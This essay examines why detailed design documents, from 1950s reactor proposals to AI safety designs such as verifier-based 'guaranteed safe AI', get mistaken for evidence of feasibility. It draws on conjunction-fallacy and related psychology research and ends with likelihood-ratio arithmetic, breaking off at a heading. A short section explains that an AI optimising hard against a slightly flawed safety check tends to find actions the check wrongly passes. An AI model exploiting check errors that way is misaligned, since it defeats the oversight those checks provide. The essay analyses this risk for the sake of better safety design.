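# Mistaking a detailed blueprint for evidence that an AI safety design is feasible

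## What a blueprint shows and what feasibility requires

Proposals for advanced AI systems, and for ways of keeping them safe, often reach the public as long design documents before anyone has built the system. These documents list the parts, show how they connect and sometimes give formulas for what each part should compute. Readers who cannot check the engineering have little to judge by except how thorough the document looks, so they can easily mistake a thorough document for a workable design. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the early 1950s, when far more reactors had been designed than built, and one of them wrote an account of it that engineers still share.

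### Rickover's academic and practical reactors

In June 1953 Hyman Rickover, the US Navy captain in charge of building a nuclear-powered submarine, wrote a short editorial for a classified engineering journal. *Paper Reactors, Real Reactors* (Rickover, 1953) divides reactors into "academic" and "practical" ones and lists eight characteristics of each. An academic reactor is simple, small, cheap and light. It can be built quickly, it needs very little development because most of its parts are off the shelf, and nobody is building it. A practical reactor is complicated, large, heavy and very expensive. It is being built now, it is behind schedule, and it requires an immense amount of work on items that look trivial, especially corrosion.

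Rickover's argument rests on a worked example that many reprints of the editorial leave out. *Admiral Rickover's 'Paper Reactor' memo* (Rickover, 1953), a fuller text, describes a fairly conventional academic power reactor. The design assumes that uranium rods yield at least 10,000 megawatt-days of energy per ton of fuel, that a simple metal cladding keeps the radioactive fission products inside the rods, and that the rods sit in high-pressure water at 600 °F. At the time, no fuel element of that type had exceeded 4,000 megawatt-days per ton. Eight years of work at the Hanford site and related laboratories had not produced a cladding that performed really satisfactorily in water even at 200 °F. A leak in the cladding would be serious, because uranium reacts violently with water at the higher temperature. Each of these assumptions takes up one line in the written design, and the ones that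 nobody could yet meet look the same as the easy ones.

Rickover was writing for people who had to decide on atomic power without knowing reactors intimately, and in the summer of 1953 they faced several decisions. Time magazine reported later that year that on 31 May a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran American nuclear development, had opened a valve in Idaho and set Rickover's prototype submarine plant turning a shaft. That same spring the Secretary of Defense had cancelled the military requirement for another of Rickover's projects, a reactor for an aircraft carrier. The Commission then had to decide whether to turn the carrier reactor into a civilian power station, and it authorised the conversion in July. At the end of that month the congressional committee on atomic energy asked the Commission for a five-year plan for all reactor development. According to Davis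 (2014), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, the Commission counted "perhaps 80 or more" reactor concepts and chose five to develop.

Anyone choosing among eighty concepts depends on what their advocates report, and Rickover thought those reports were systematically biased. A designer working on paper can erase mistakes, while a practical designer's mistakes stay visible to everyone. People with academic reactors have more time to write reports and give talks, and they speak fluently and confidently because they have not yet run into the hidden difficulties of their plans. The builders "speak less and worry more." If he was right, a decision-maker who relies on how much advocates say and how confidently they say it will tend to favour the designs that have had the least practical work.

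The Commission's rankings fit this rather well. It graded its five chosen designs by how soon they would be ready for large-scale testing and how cheaply they might one day make electricity, and Davis notes that the two orders were almost exactly opposite. The homogeneous reactor, in which the fuel is dissolved or suspended in a fluid, ranked first for long-run economy but was more than five years from readiness. The pressurized-water reactor, Rickover's type, ranked last for economy but was ready to build, and it went on to dominate much of the industry. The rankings alone don't show whether the newer designs really had better prospects or whether nobody had yet found out what was wrong with them.

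Rickover was not a neutral witness. He ran one of the competing designs, and his categories favour whoever already has hardware. The paper designers were also right about the physics. According to a note to the fuller text of the memo, reactors now get beyond 60,000 megawatt-days per ton in hot, high-pressure water, six times the "academic" figure. In 1953 the paper designers lacked a way to get there and an idea of how long it would take. *A Word to the Wise* (2025), from the fusion newsletter QED Fusion, recirculated the memo, and Power Magazine's *Hyman Rickover on Nuclear Designs* applied it to the hype around molten salt, thorium and other newer reactor types. But while the memo is a good reason to discount the claimed advantages of a reactor nobody has built, it is no reason to think the reactor will fail.

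### Blueprints, components, interfaces and demonstrations

The same distinction applies outside nuclear power, but stating it generally requires a few terms. A *blueprint* is a description, written before a system exists, of the system's parts, what each part does and how the parts connect. A *component* is one part of a blueprint, with a stated job, inputs and outputs. An *interface* specifies what passes between two components, in what form and how accurately.

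Accuracy requirements are the easiest thing to leave out of a drawing. An arrow from a box marked "sensor" to a box marked "controller" shows that the controller receives a temperature, but not how many degrees off or how late the reading can be before the controller does the wrong thing. Two teams can each build a component that matches its description and then find that one component's output is useless to the other.

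A *demonstration* is a built part or system that does its stated job under conditions set in advance. Otherwise, the builder could nearly always find some conditions under which it works.

A demonstration can reveal problems that a blueprint leaves out, as happened with one reactor coolant. In the late 1940s Walter Zinn, who directed the Argonne laboratory in Chicago, ran weekly seminars at which he asked his scientists questions such as which organic substance they would use to cool a reactor. A few years later, as Idaho National Laboratory (2024) recounts, his staff were able to irradiate a promising candidate, a diphenyl, and it began to break down. The compound released hydrogen gas in small bubbles, which absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed. In a blueprint, the coolant's only function was to carry heat away, and a description of that function did not include this interference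 with the reactor.

### Four questions about feasibility

To call a design feasible is to answer yes to four questions:

- Is the design possible in principle?
- Can someone build each component?
- Do the components work together at the scale the job requires?
- Is the result safe in use, at a cost someone will pay?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. The smoke-extraction system at Berlin's new airport is a good example because it involved no exotic science. It was well known that fans and vents can clear smoke from a building, and workers had installed the components. The airport was due to open on 3 June 2012, but in May its operators postponed the opening because of problems with fire protection. The trade publication IFSEC Insider reported that the airport's technical chief, Manfred Koertgen, said the smoke extractors were in place but doubted that they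 could be operational by the opening date.

Much of the difficulty seems to have been in the interfaces. According to the airport's announcement in eGlobal Travel Media (2019), a central control system had to coordinate the fresh air supply with mechanical smoke extraction, for example by matching exterior openings to fans. The building authority also wanted proof that extraction would work in every scenario it had set. Some years after the missed opening, DW's *Berlin's new airport potentially hit by another delay* reported that the airport had covered 175 of 188 scenarios and would need several weeks just to draw up plans for the other 13. Inspectors passed the control system without defects in April 2019, almost seven years after the postponement, according to Airside International. In January 2020, Perlberg (2020) watched a routine safety test that the airport had failed before. Workers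 pumped artificial smoke into the check-in hall, the alarm sounded and the extractors started up.

Although the Berlin system was feasible in principle and so were its components, it went years without confirmation that the components worked together. None of its problems made it permanently infeasible. But a reader could have learned almost nothing about when the airport could open from a complete set of drawings in 2012, even one showing every fan and duct.

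A design can also get as far as regulatory certification and still fail on cost. In January 2023 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, certified a small reactor by the company NuScale. Fortune (2023) reported the company's statement that its application had come with more than 2 million pages of supporting material. In the same article David Schlissel, an analyst who had studied NuScale's finances, voiced concern about what the plant would cost. That November the utilities behind the first planned plant terminated the project, according to the NRC. The projected cost had risen steeply and too few buyers had signed up for the power. The certified design was not exactly the one the utilities planned to use, which was a later, 77-megawatt version of the module rather than the 50-megawatt one that had just been certified. And one cancelled project does not prove that nobody will ever buy the reactor.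 Still, the 2 million pages were meant to persuade a regulator that the reactor was safe, and they could not establish whether customers would accept the price.

### Why a safety design has more to prove

A safety design for AI has a harder job than a smoke-extraction system, because fires do not adapt to the system. The design must work while leaving the AI useful enough that someone will run it. A filter that blocks every output is safe but useless. The design must also keep its safety property, the assurance that certain outcomes will not happen, when the AI becomes more capable and when someone is trying to defeat the design.

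Suppose an airport opens with Berlin's figures, which are proof for 175 of 188 fire scenarios, or 93 per cent. Unless the missing 13 are the likely ones, a real fire will probably be one the engineers have covered. But an arsonist who has seen the list will choose one of the 13. Coverage that protects well against accidents can therefore give almost no protection against someone who searches for the gaps.

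An AI system can find the flaws in a safety check without an outside attacker or any malice. If it searches many possible actions for the ones that score best, and the check is slightly wrong, it will tend to find actions that the check passes by mistake, because a mistaken pass can be an easy way to a high score. A more capable system searches more widely, so it may find errors that a weaker one would miss.

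If a demonstration shows that a checking component stops every harmful output from today's AI systems, that is a real result about those systems. Extending it to a stronger system takes a separate argument, and a blueprint for a safety design has to include that argument as well as the list of parts. An engineer who has tested a bridge at twice its expected load can say what "twice" means, but it is much less clear what the equivalent margin would be for an AI system whose future abilities nobody has measured.

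### Three families of AI design

The gap between describing a design and showing that it is feasible differs across three families of AI design. The first is *cognitive architectures*, which are designs for a whole mind, divided into modules such as memory, perception and planning. Examples are Ben Goertzel's CogPrime and the architecture Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. An author can name every module and sensibly describe its purpose well before anyone knows how to build one that does its job.

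AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent. The definition is exact, but no computer can run it. Anyone who wants a working program has to approximate it and then show how much of the ideal agent's behaviour the approximation preserves.

*Guaranteed safe AI* designs have three parts. A world model predicts what follows from an action, a safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that an action or program meets the specification, relative to the world model. Some versions use these parts as a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world, letting through only verified outputs. These designs borrow from formal verification, the practice of using machine-checked mathematical proofs to show that a system meets a stated specification.

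### The mistake, and what it leaves standing

It is a mistake to treat a complete description of a design as evidence that anyone can build it. An author can complete the description by specifying every component and connection, but whether a cladding holds up in water at 600 °F depends on the cladding itself, however detailed the description. Some design documents do contain evidence, such as test results or a proof that a component meets its requirements, but that evidence would count just as much in a two-page note.

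It can still be reasonable to study a blueprint or pay for work on one. Suppose an experiment costs $1 million and has a one-in-fifty chance of producing a working design worth $100 million. The expected return is $2 million, so the experiment is worth funding for anyone who can afford to lose the money. But with the same chance of success, it would be reckless to close an existing power station on the assumption that the new design will replace it.

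The Atomic Energy Commission kept these two judgments apart in its five-year plan. It funded all five designs, including the homogeneous reactor, which it expected to need considerable research and development. Oak Ridge's first experimental reactor of that type had produced 1,000 kilowatts, and the plan was to follow it with one of 5,000. The Commission proposed a full-scale plant only for the pressurized-water type. The government was also paying for a metal-cooled naval reactor and for nuclear-powered aircraft. According to Davis, unforeseen technical problems kept both programmes from ever being deployed fully successfully. Funding them may still have been reasonable at the time. A government could likewise fund research into a verifier for AI and risk losing the grant if the verifier proves unbuildable, but if it relaxed its other precautions because it had read a convincing design,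 it would be exposed to whatever those precautions would have stopped.

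## Why added detail makes a design look more likely to work

Detail seems to make a design more convincing even when it adds no evidence, which matters if a convincing design can lead a government to relax its precautions. The support for this effect comes from psychology experiments on subjects far from engineering, such as diplomatic crises and medical diagnoses, and some of these experiments have held up much better than others.

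### An invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman gave a questionnaire to 115 professional forecasters at an international congress in Istanbul, which they reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most were analysts at companies, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their jobs. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend diplomatic relations that year.

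The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. These can't both be right, because the suspension happens whenever both events happen, so it must be at least as likely as the two together. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B) for any events A and B, however they are connected. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction rule, and called a violation of it in a direct comparison the *conjunction fallacy*.

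They argued that people asked for a probability rarely count possibilities. People instead judge something easier, such as how well the pieces of a story fit together or how strongly a cause would bring about an effect, and shift their estimate towards that judgment. A forecaster who reads the longer version naturally thinks about how likely a break in relations would be if Poland were invaded. Because an invasion would have been a good reason to break off relations, the forecaster arrives at a fairly high number, and then doesn't lower it enough to allow for how unlikely the invasion is.

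The same thing happened with 245 Canadian students. Some estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983, and their average was 2.2 per cent. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent.

One reasonable objection is that the longer version may have reminded its readers of a route to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. In that case the detail helped them, and the mistake was the low estimate from the forecasters who never thought of Poland. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The experiment shows that at least one of the two averages is wrong, but not which. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and even help to establish that an outcome is feasible,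 but they objected to using scenarios as the main way of assigning probabilities. A direct replication of the Istanbul study is hard to find, so the result for professional forecasters rests mostly on that one afternoon's questionnaires and on similar results with other people.

### Why the connections matter

Added detail raises people's estimates more when it seems to help explain the outcome. In another of their problems, Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students that a health survey of adult men in British Columbia had picked a Mr F. at random. They asked which was more probable, that Mr F. had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58 per cent chose the second. For a new group of 90 students, they changed the longer option to "Mr F. has had a heart attack and Mr G. is over 55". The share making this error fell to 29 per cent. Each fact was as likely as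 before, but age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

Adding a motive had a similar effect. Students read about Mr P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. When one conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23 per cent ranked it above the conclusion that he was a drug addict. When the conclusion also included his motive, to stop the employee talking to the police, 50 per cent did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it gives a reasonable explanation, seems fairly likely by itself and would not immediately occur to the reader.

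A blueprint supplies details of this kind. An arrow from a memory component to a planning component gives the reader a reason to think the planner might succeed, since it can draw on past experience. The reader then judges how well the planner would do with a good memory and forgets that somebody still has to build the memory. The forecasters may have made a similar mistake by judging how likely a diplomatic break would be if an invasion had already happened. Each added component makes the design seem more coherent, even though it is one more thing that has to work.

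A detail does much less to make a story seem likely when it clashes with the rest of the story. Tversky and Kahneman described a man named Bill as unimaginative and lifeless, and people did not rate him as likely to be both bored by music and a keen jazz player. So a design whose parts obviously conflict should not benefit much from its detail. But designers choose the parts of a blueprint to fit each other, and on paper they nearly always do.

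### How well the conjunction fallacy has held up

Most of the later argument has been about a question Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates. The students read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and bright, and who as a student cared about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Asked whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller.

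Knowing the subject did not help much in a medical version of the problem. The researchers asked 103 practising internists to rank how likely various symptoms were in a patient with a blood clot in the lung or a similar condition. On average, 91 per cent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Of 62 doctors asked, 60 said they had not taken the lone symptom to mean "this and nothing else", a reading that could have explained their ranking. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the same error in a version of the Linda problem that put the two statements side by side.

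The wording of the question also greatly affects how many people make this error. In a numerical version of the heart attack problem, 65 per cent of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 25 per cent when the question was how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11 per cent when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. This suggests that readers would judge a blueprint more accurately if they first judged each component separately, although nobody seems to have tested this on blueprints.

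Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, thought that such results left little of the original effect. He believed that people misread the word "and", and that asking for frequencies would remove the error. He and Kahneman agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published them as *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001). Besides Linda, the experiments used James, a dropout from a bohemian family, and asked about Republicans, artists and Republicans who were artists. The experiments did not settle the matter. According to a later summary in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), Kahneman's prediction held in two of three experiments for Linda and in only one of three for James.

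Chandrashekar and colleagues then repeated the test with 1,032 people recruited online, after registering their hypotheses and analyses. Participants asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers said about 10 on average. Those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" said about 19, and those given a stricter wording meant to remove any doubt about "and" said nearly 20. The difference was about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions. There was no such effect for James, where the average was about 18 for "Republicans" and 15 for "Republicans and artists". So the Linda result is solid, but a detail that fits the description doesn't always raise the estimate, and it is not clear in advance when it will.

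Incentives and discussion can make the conjunction fallacy less common. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* used Tversky and Kahneman's design with mild incentives for a correct answer, and significantly fewer people made the error than in 1983. The rate fell dramatically when participants could consult each other, especially as groups grew from two people to three. Incentives are not always enough, though. In one of the original experiments, 125 students chose which sequence of colours would turn up on a die, with a real $25 at stake, and 65 per cent picked a sequence that contained all of a shorter option and so had to be less likely. Still, a committee that discusses a design has a better chance of noticing the problem than someone reading it alone, at least if one member knows the conjunction rule and says so.

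### Listing the ways a thing can happen

Tversky later developed a broader account with Derek Koehler. *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" describes the same event as "death from an accident", but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler called listing the specific cases in this way *unpacking*. Unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability, and unpacking the alternatives lowers it.

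Listing types of accident doesn't change the event, so its judged probability should stay the same, whereas adding an invasion in the Polish case makes the event narrower and so less likely.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital physicians at Stanford. Half of them assigned probabilities to gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and on average gave "none of the above" 50 per cent. The other half had a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. They gave those three conditions and the remaining "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. Gastroenteritis fell from 31 per cent to 16, although both groups were given the same description of the patient.

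In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility and did not overlap, so the average estimates should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 164. Added detail also affected treatment decisions. Medical students were more willing to order a brain scan for a patient with fever and headache when the case notes named several possible diagnoses (32 per cent) than when they named only sinusitis (20 per cent).

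Redelmeier and colleagues considered whether naming a diagnosis works as a hint, because people may assume that no one would ask about an unlikely one. They thought hints might contribute to the results but could not fully explain them. When there were only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, separate groups' estimates added up to 99 per cent, whereas hints should have raised both estimates. The physicians in Tel Aviv also knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had less reason to treat the question as a hint.

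Unpacking also has an effect outside medicine. In *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), staff of large international accounting firms judged a hypothesis about an audit client more than twice as likely when it was split into four hypotheses that together meant the same thing. But when Leblanc (1996) suggested alternative diagnoses to novice diagnosticians, their belief in the original diagnosis did not fall as the theory predicts.

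A blueprint usually describes how a design will work in much more detail than how it could fail. It may contain forty pages on perception, memory and planning and one sentence on the risk that "integration may prove challenging". If added detail affects readers of designs as it does doctors, they will give too much weight to the forty pages and too little to the sentence. Tversky and Kahneman noted a related imbalance in 1983. A plan succeeds through a series of steps that each look likely, while it can fail in many ways that each look unlikely, and people who reason from scenarios tend to overestimate the chance of success. Redelmeier and colleagues proposed that doctors describe the alternatives in as much detail as the favoured diagnosis. For a design, that would mean listing the ways it could fail about as specifically as its parts.

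### Feeling that one understands a machine

In their 2002 paper *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested whether people know how well they understand devices. Participants rated their understanding of things such as crossbows, sewing machines and microchips, then wrote out, step by step, how some of them worked. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings were lower. The first study used only 16 graduate students, but further studies in the paper found the same pattern in other groups. Rozenblit and Keil called it the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

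Adults judge their knowledge of procedures, stories and facts much more accurately than their knowledge of how things work (Mills and Keil, 2004, *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*). Someone who can't name a country's capital notices at once, but with a machine people can more easily mistake knowing what the parts are for knowing how they affect each other. Rozenblit and Keil found that this illusion of understanding was stronger for devices with a high ratio of visible to hidden parts, which would make sense if seeing a part makes people feel they understand it.

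A block diagram makes every part visible. A reader looks at a box marked "world model" with an arrow to a box marked "planner", follows the arrow, and feels that they know how the system would choose an action. Writing out what passes along the arrow would often show that they don't. But readers of a design document seldom have to do that, so nothing prompts them to lower the rating. (Component names can add to the feeling, a problem that belongs with the cognitive architectures.)

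Designers may not be much safer than readers. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, described ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and noted recent views that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that scientific thinking could suffer from the same illusion. That argument extends laboratory work on ordinary people to scientists, though, and an engineer who has to make a part work will discover the gaps sooner than a reader will.

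People may also think they understand how a thing works because they have been told that someone else does, even if nobody has explained it to them. Sloman and Rabb proposed this in 2016, as Jones explains in a thesis on the legal consequences. A design document with a distinguished author and a long list of references might have this effect on a reader, since it suggests that somebody knows how each part works.

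Readers who discover that they don't understand a design as well as they thought may still believe that someone can build it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who tried to explain how a government policy would work rated their understanding lower and became more moderate about the policy. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio (2021) tried to reproduce the move towards moderation in three preregistered experiments and failed. A reader who finds that they can't explain the planner may assume that the author could.

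### Irrelevant neuroscience and a stray equation

The added detail in the Linda and Poland experiments was related to the question, but Deena Weisberg and colleagues tested irrelevant detail in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation that was either good or just restated the finding. Some explanations also included a remark about the brain that added nothing to the logic, for instance that scans had shown activity in a region already known to be involved.

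Weisberg and colleagues tested 81 adults with no training in neuroscience, 22 students in an introductory neuroscience course and 48 experts. The untrained adults and the students, but not the experts, found explanations more satisfying when the explanations mentioned the brain. The effect was largest for bad explanations.

The finding that superfluous neuroscience makes explanations seem better has held up fairly well. Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) found it again in four experiments with 385 college students, and the effect was stronger than that of superfluous material from other prestigious sciences. This suggests that the brain may have a special appeal in explanations of behaviour, and that technical language in general, including in engineering designs, may have less.

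The evidence that pictures make an explanation more persuasive is much weaker than the evidence for added text. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in 2008 that people rated the reasoning in a science article more highly when a brain image accompanied it, and the finding became a popular warning about brain scans in courtrooms and newspapers. Robert Michael and colleagues (2013) tried to build on the finding but couldn't reproduce it, so they ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants. After combining their data with the original results, they concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that pictures added nothing to the effect of the text. These results give little reason to think that diagrams alone make a design document more persuasive. If diagrams do matter, it is more likely because of what they lead readers to believe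 about the design's parts and connections.

Kimmo Eriksson's *The Nonsense Math Effect* (2012) tested the effect of adding an equation, which is closer to the formulas in a blueprint. Eriksson showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. He added a sentence from an unrelated paper to one of the abstracts, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate the research higher when its abstract had the equation. The effect did not appear among those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

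In a blueprint, a formula that constrains nothing would trigger this effect. For example, a document might define the value of an action as a weighted sum of safety and usefulness without giving a method for measuring either. The formula looks exact, but a builder could not calculate a number from it. Eriksson's result suggests that a mathematically trained reader would notice the problem and that a minister or a journalist might not. However, the result comes from a single online study, and its participants judged the quality of research, not whether anything would work.

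### Imagining that it works

Derek Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed experiments in which participants imagined that something had happened, or explained why it might happen, and afterwards thought it more likely. For example, before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group tended to rate the victory it had imagined as more likely than the other group did, even though neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

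Koehler proposed that any task that makes people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it. During the task, they interpret the evidence as if the hypothesis were true. They notice what fits and look for more of it, and they don't fully return to their earlier view afterward. Thinking through the opposite outcome can reduce the effect.

Design documents lead readers to imagine a working system on almost every page, because they describe the system in the present tense. To follow a sentence like "The verifier receives a proposed action and checks the attached proof", readers have to picture a verifier that works, even though none exists. By the end of a long document, they have spent an hour or two imagining the system working and perhaps a few minutes imagining it failing.

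Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. This made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. If the same holds for designs, a clear ten-page blueprint might be more persuasive than an exhaustive one that nobody can keep in their head. Most of this research dates from the 1970s and 1980s, when samples were small and researchers did not usually register their predictions in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the large replication of the Linda problem.

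### From the laboratory to design documents

None of these experiments asked people whether a proposed machine could be built, and there seems to be no published experiment that varies the detail in an AI design and measures how feasible readers think it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, used the Polish study in his essay *Conjunction Fallacy* to warn readers about futurists who add many details to their predictions. The warning is sensible, but it is an inference from diplomacy to technology, as is the claim that a blueprint's detail makes it look more feasible than it is.

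*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) is the nearest thing to an engineering test of this effect. It studied the diagrams engineers use to organise everything that could go wrong with a system, and varied how they presented the possible reasons a car won't start. The results it summarises only partly support the idea that detail persuades. Splitting one branch of the tree into two made that kind of fault seem more important, as support theory would later predict, but adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects. People were also quite insensitive to causes the researchers had left out.

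This suggests that a blueprint may mislead more by looking complete than by how much it contains. Readers then do not ask what is missing, such as the hydrogen that Argonne's organic coolant gave off. But a car is a familiar machine that already exists, and people who have some idea of why cars break down may be less easily persuaded by detail than people reading about an artificial mind.

Readers also have some reason to be impressed by detail, because it is often a fair sign of competence. Somebody who has worked out what each component must pass to the next has probably found and fixed some problems, and most people who haven't done that work can't describe it at length. *Psychological Insights for Judging Expertise and Implications for Adversarial Legal Contexts*, a review of how people decide which experts to trust, describes a similar problem in court, where laypeople have to evaluate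 experts who know far more than they do. Detail is also useful in itself, because a specific design gives critics more to refute than a vague one. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out that a hypothesis has to risk refutation to be worth much. They did not think this explained the conjunction fallacy, because people also commit it when they give numerical estimates and choose bets.

The experiments don't show how much of the response to detail is reasonable, because the researchers wrote the details themselves. A stray equation that they added to an abstract was no evidence of the competence of the person who did the research, so readers were wrong to be impressed by it. But a real designer's equations may be good evidence of the designer's competence. To test this, someone could collect old designs, some that engineers built and some that they abandoned as unworkable, and prepare a short and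 a long version of each. Engineers who did not know the outcomes would then rate how likely each design was to work. If the long versions raised the ratings of the failures as much as those of the successes, the extra detail would be misleading. If they mainly raised the ratings of the successes, readers would be right to give the detail some weight.

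## How far a detailed design should move the odds

The weight a reader should give to detail depends on how often people describe unworkable designs in equal detail. A detailed document is strong evidence that a design is feasible if people write such documents for nearly every workable design and hardly any unworkable ones, but it is weak evidence if they write them for both, however good the document is.

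### The likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of finding a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody seems to have counted how many infeasible AI designs have blueprints. Suppose a new design has a 5 per cent chance of being feasible (odds of 1 to 19), and that authors write full blueprints for 90 per cent of feasible designs and 60 per cent of infeasible ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so seeing a full blueprint raises the odds to 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7 per cent.

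Of 1,000 such designs, 50 are feasible, and 45 of those have a blueprint. The other 950 are infeasible, and 570 of those have one. The figure stays so low because only 45 of the 615 blueprints are for feasible designs.

Suppose the designers have demonstrated the hardest part of their design, which happens with 50 per cent of feasible designs and 5 per cent of infeasible ones. The demonstration is 10 times as likely if the design is feasible, so it raises the probability of feasibility from the original 5 per cent to about 34 per cent. It is strong evidence, even though half of feasible designs never get one, because it is so rare among infeasible designs. A blueprint would raise the probability only to about 8 per cent, even if every feasible design had one, as long as 60 per cent of infeasible designs had one too.

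With these numbers, the lack of a blueprint is more informative than its presence. Of the designs without one, 5 are feasible and 380 are infeasible, so a design without a blueprint has about a 1.3 per cent chance of being feasible. A funder could reasonably refuse to consider proposals without a blueprint and still not be much impressed by those that have one.

People who disagree about how much a blueprint shows may be disagreeing about the 60 per cent, the share of infeasible designs that have one. If that share were only 10 per cent, the ratio would be 9, and a blueprint would be nearly as strong evidence as the demonstration. That might be right in a field where a full blueprint takes a team several years, since many bad designs would fail before the blueprint was finished. It is much less plausible where one person, or a language model, can write a convincing blueprint in a few days.

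### Detail that could have exposed a flaw

Some details in a blueprint are much better evidence than others. An author can name a component "verifier" whether or not anyone can build it, so the name has a likelihood ratio of about 1. A calculation that an infeasible design would probably fail can have a much higher ratio.

Suppose a designer proposes a verifier that checks every state a system can be in. A system with 40 yes-or-no variables has about 1.1 trillion states, and a computer that checks a billion states a second would finish in 18 minutes. With 100 variables it would need about 40 trillion years. A designer who counts the variables and does this sum might have to abandon the design, so a good result means something. (Practical verifiers use methods that avoid visiting every state, and the designer would then need a calculation about those methods.)

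If 95 per cent of feasible designs and 20 per cent of infeasible ones would pass such a calculation, passing it raises the chance that a design is feasible from 5 per cent to 20 per cent. Passing is weaker evidence if the designer can keep adjusting the assumptions until the answer is acceptable, because infeasible designs then pass almost as often as feasible ones. It is also weak evidence when the calculation assumes that the hard part has been solved. Someone could have correctly calculated the output of Rickover's academic reactor from its assumed fuel yield and learned nothing about whether the fuel would last. A reader can ask what result would have made the designer give up, and whether the calculation could have produced it.

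### Parts that all have to work

A blueprint also shows how many things have to go right. If a design needs five parts to work, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of working, the whole design has about a 33 per cent chance (0.8⁵). With ten such parts, the chance is about 11 per cent. The connections between parts can also fail. If the five parts form a chain with four interfaces, and each interface has a 95 per cent chance of working, the design's chance falls from 33 per cent to about 27 per cent.

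Parts are rarely independent, though. Suppose the team is equally likely to be good, with a 95 per cent chance of building any given part, or weak, with a 65 per cent chance. Each part still has an 80 per cent chance on average, but the chance that all five work is now 44 per cent. Once four parts work, the team is probably good, and the fifth has about a 90 per cent chance. If all five parts depend on one unproven technique that has an 80 per cent chance of working, and are otherwise easy, the whole design also has an 80 per cent chance.

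Parts can also conflict. A world model that is accurate enough to be useful may be too large for the verifier to handle, so success with one makes success with the other less likely. Depending on how the parts affect each other, five parts with an 80 per cent chance each could have a joint chance anywhere from zero to 80 per cent. The 33 per cent figure applies if the parts don't affect each other.

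Alternatives make an even bigger difference. If each of the five parts has a second, independent route that also has an 80 per cent chance, a part fails only when both routes fail, or 4 per cent of the time. The whole design then has a 0.96⁵, or about 82 per cent, chance of working. But two routes to a verifier aren't independent if both need the same formal specification, because both fail if nobody can write it. If the second route fails 60 per cent of the time when the first has failed, instead of 20 per cent, the chance for the whole design drops to about 53 per cent.

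### The multiple-stage fallacy

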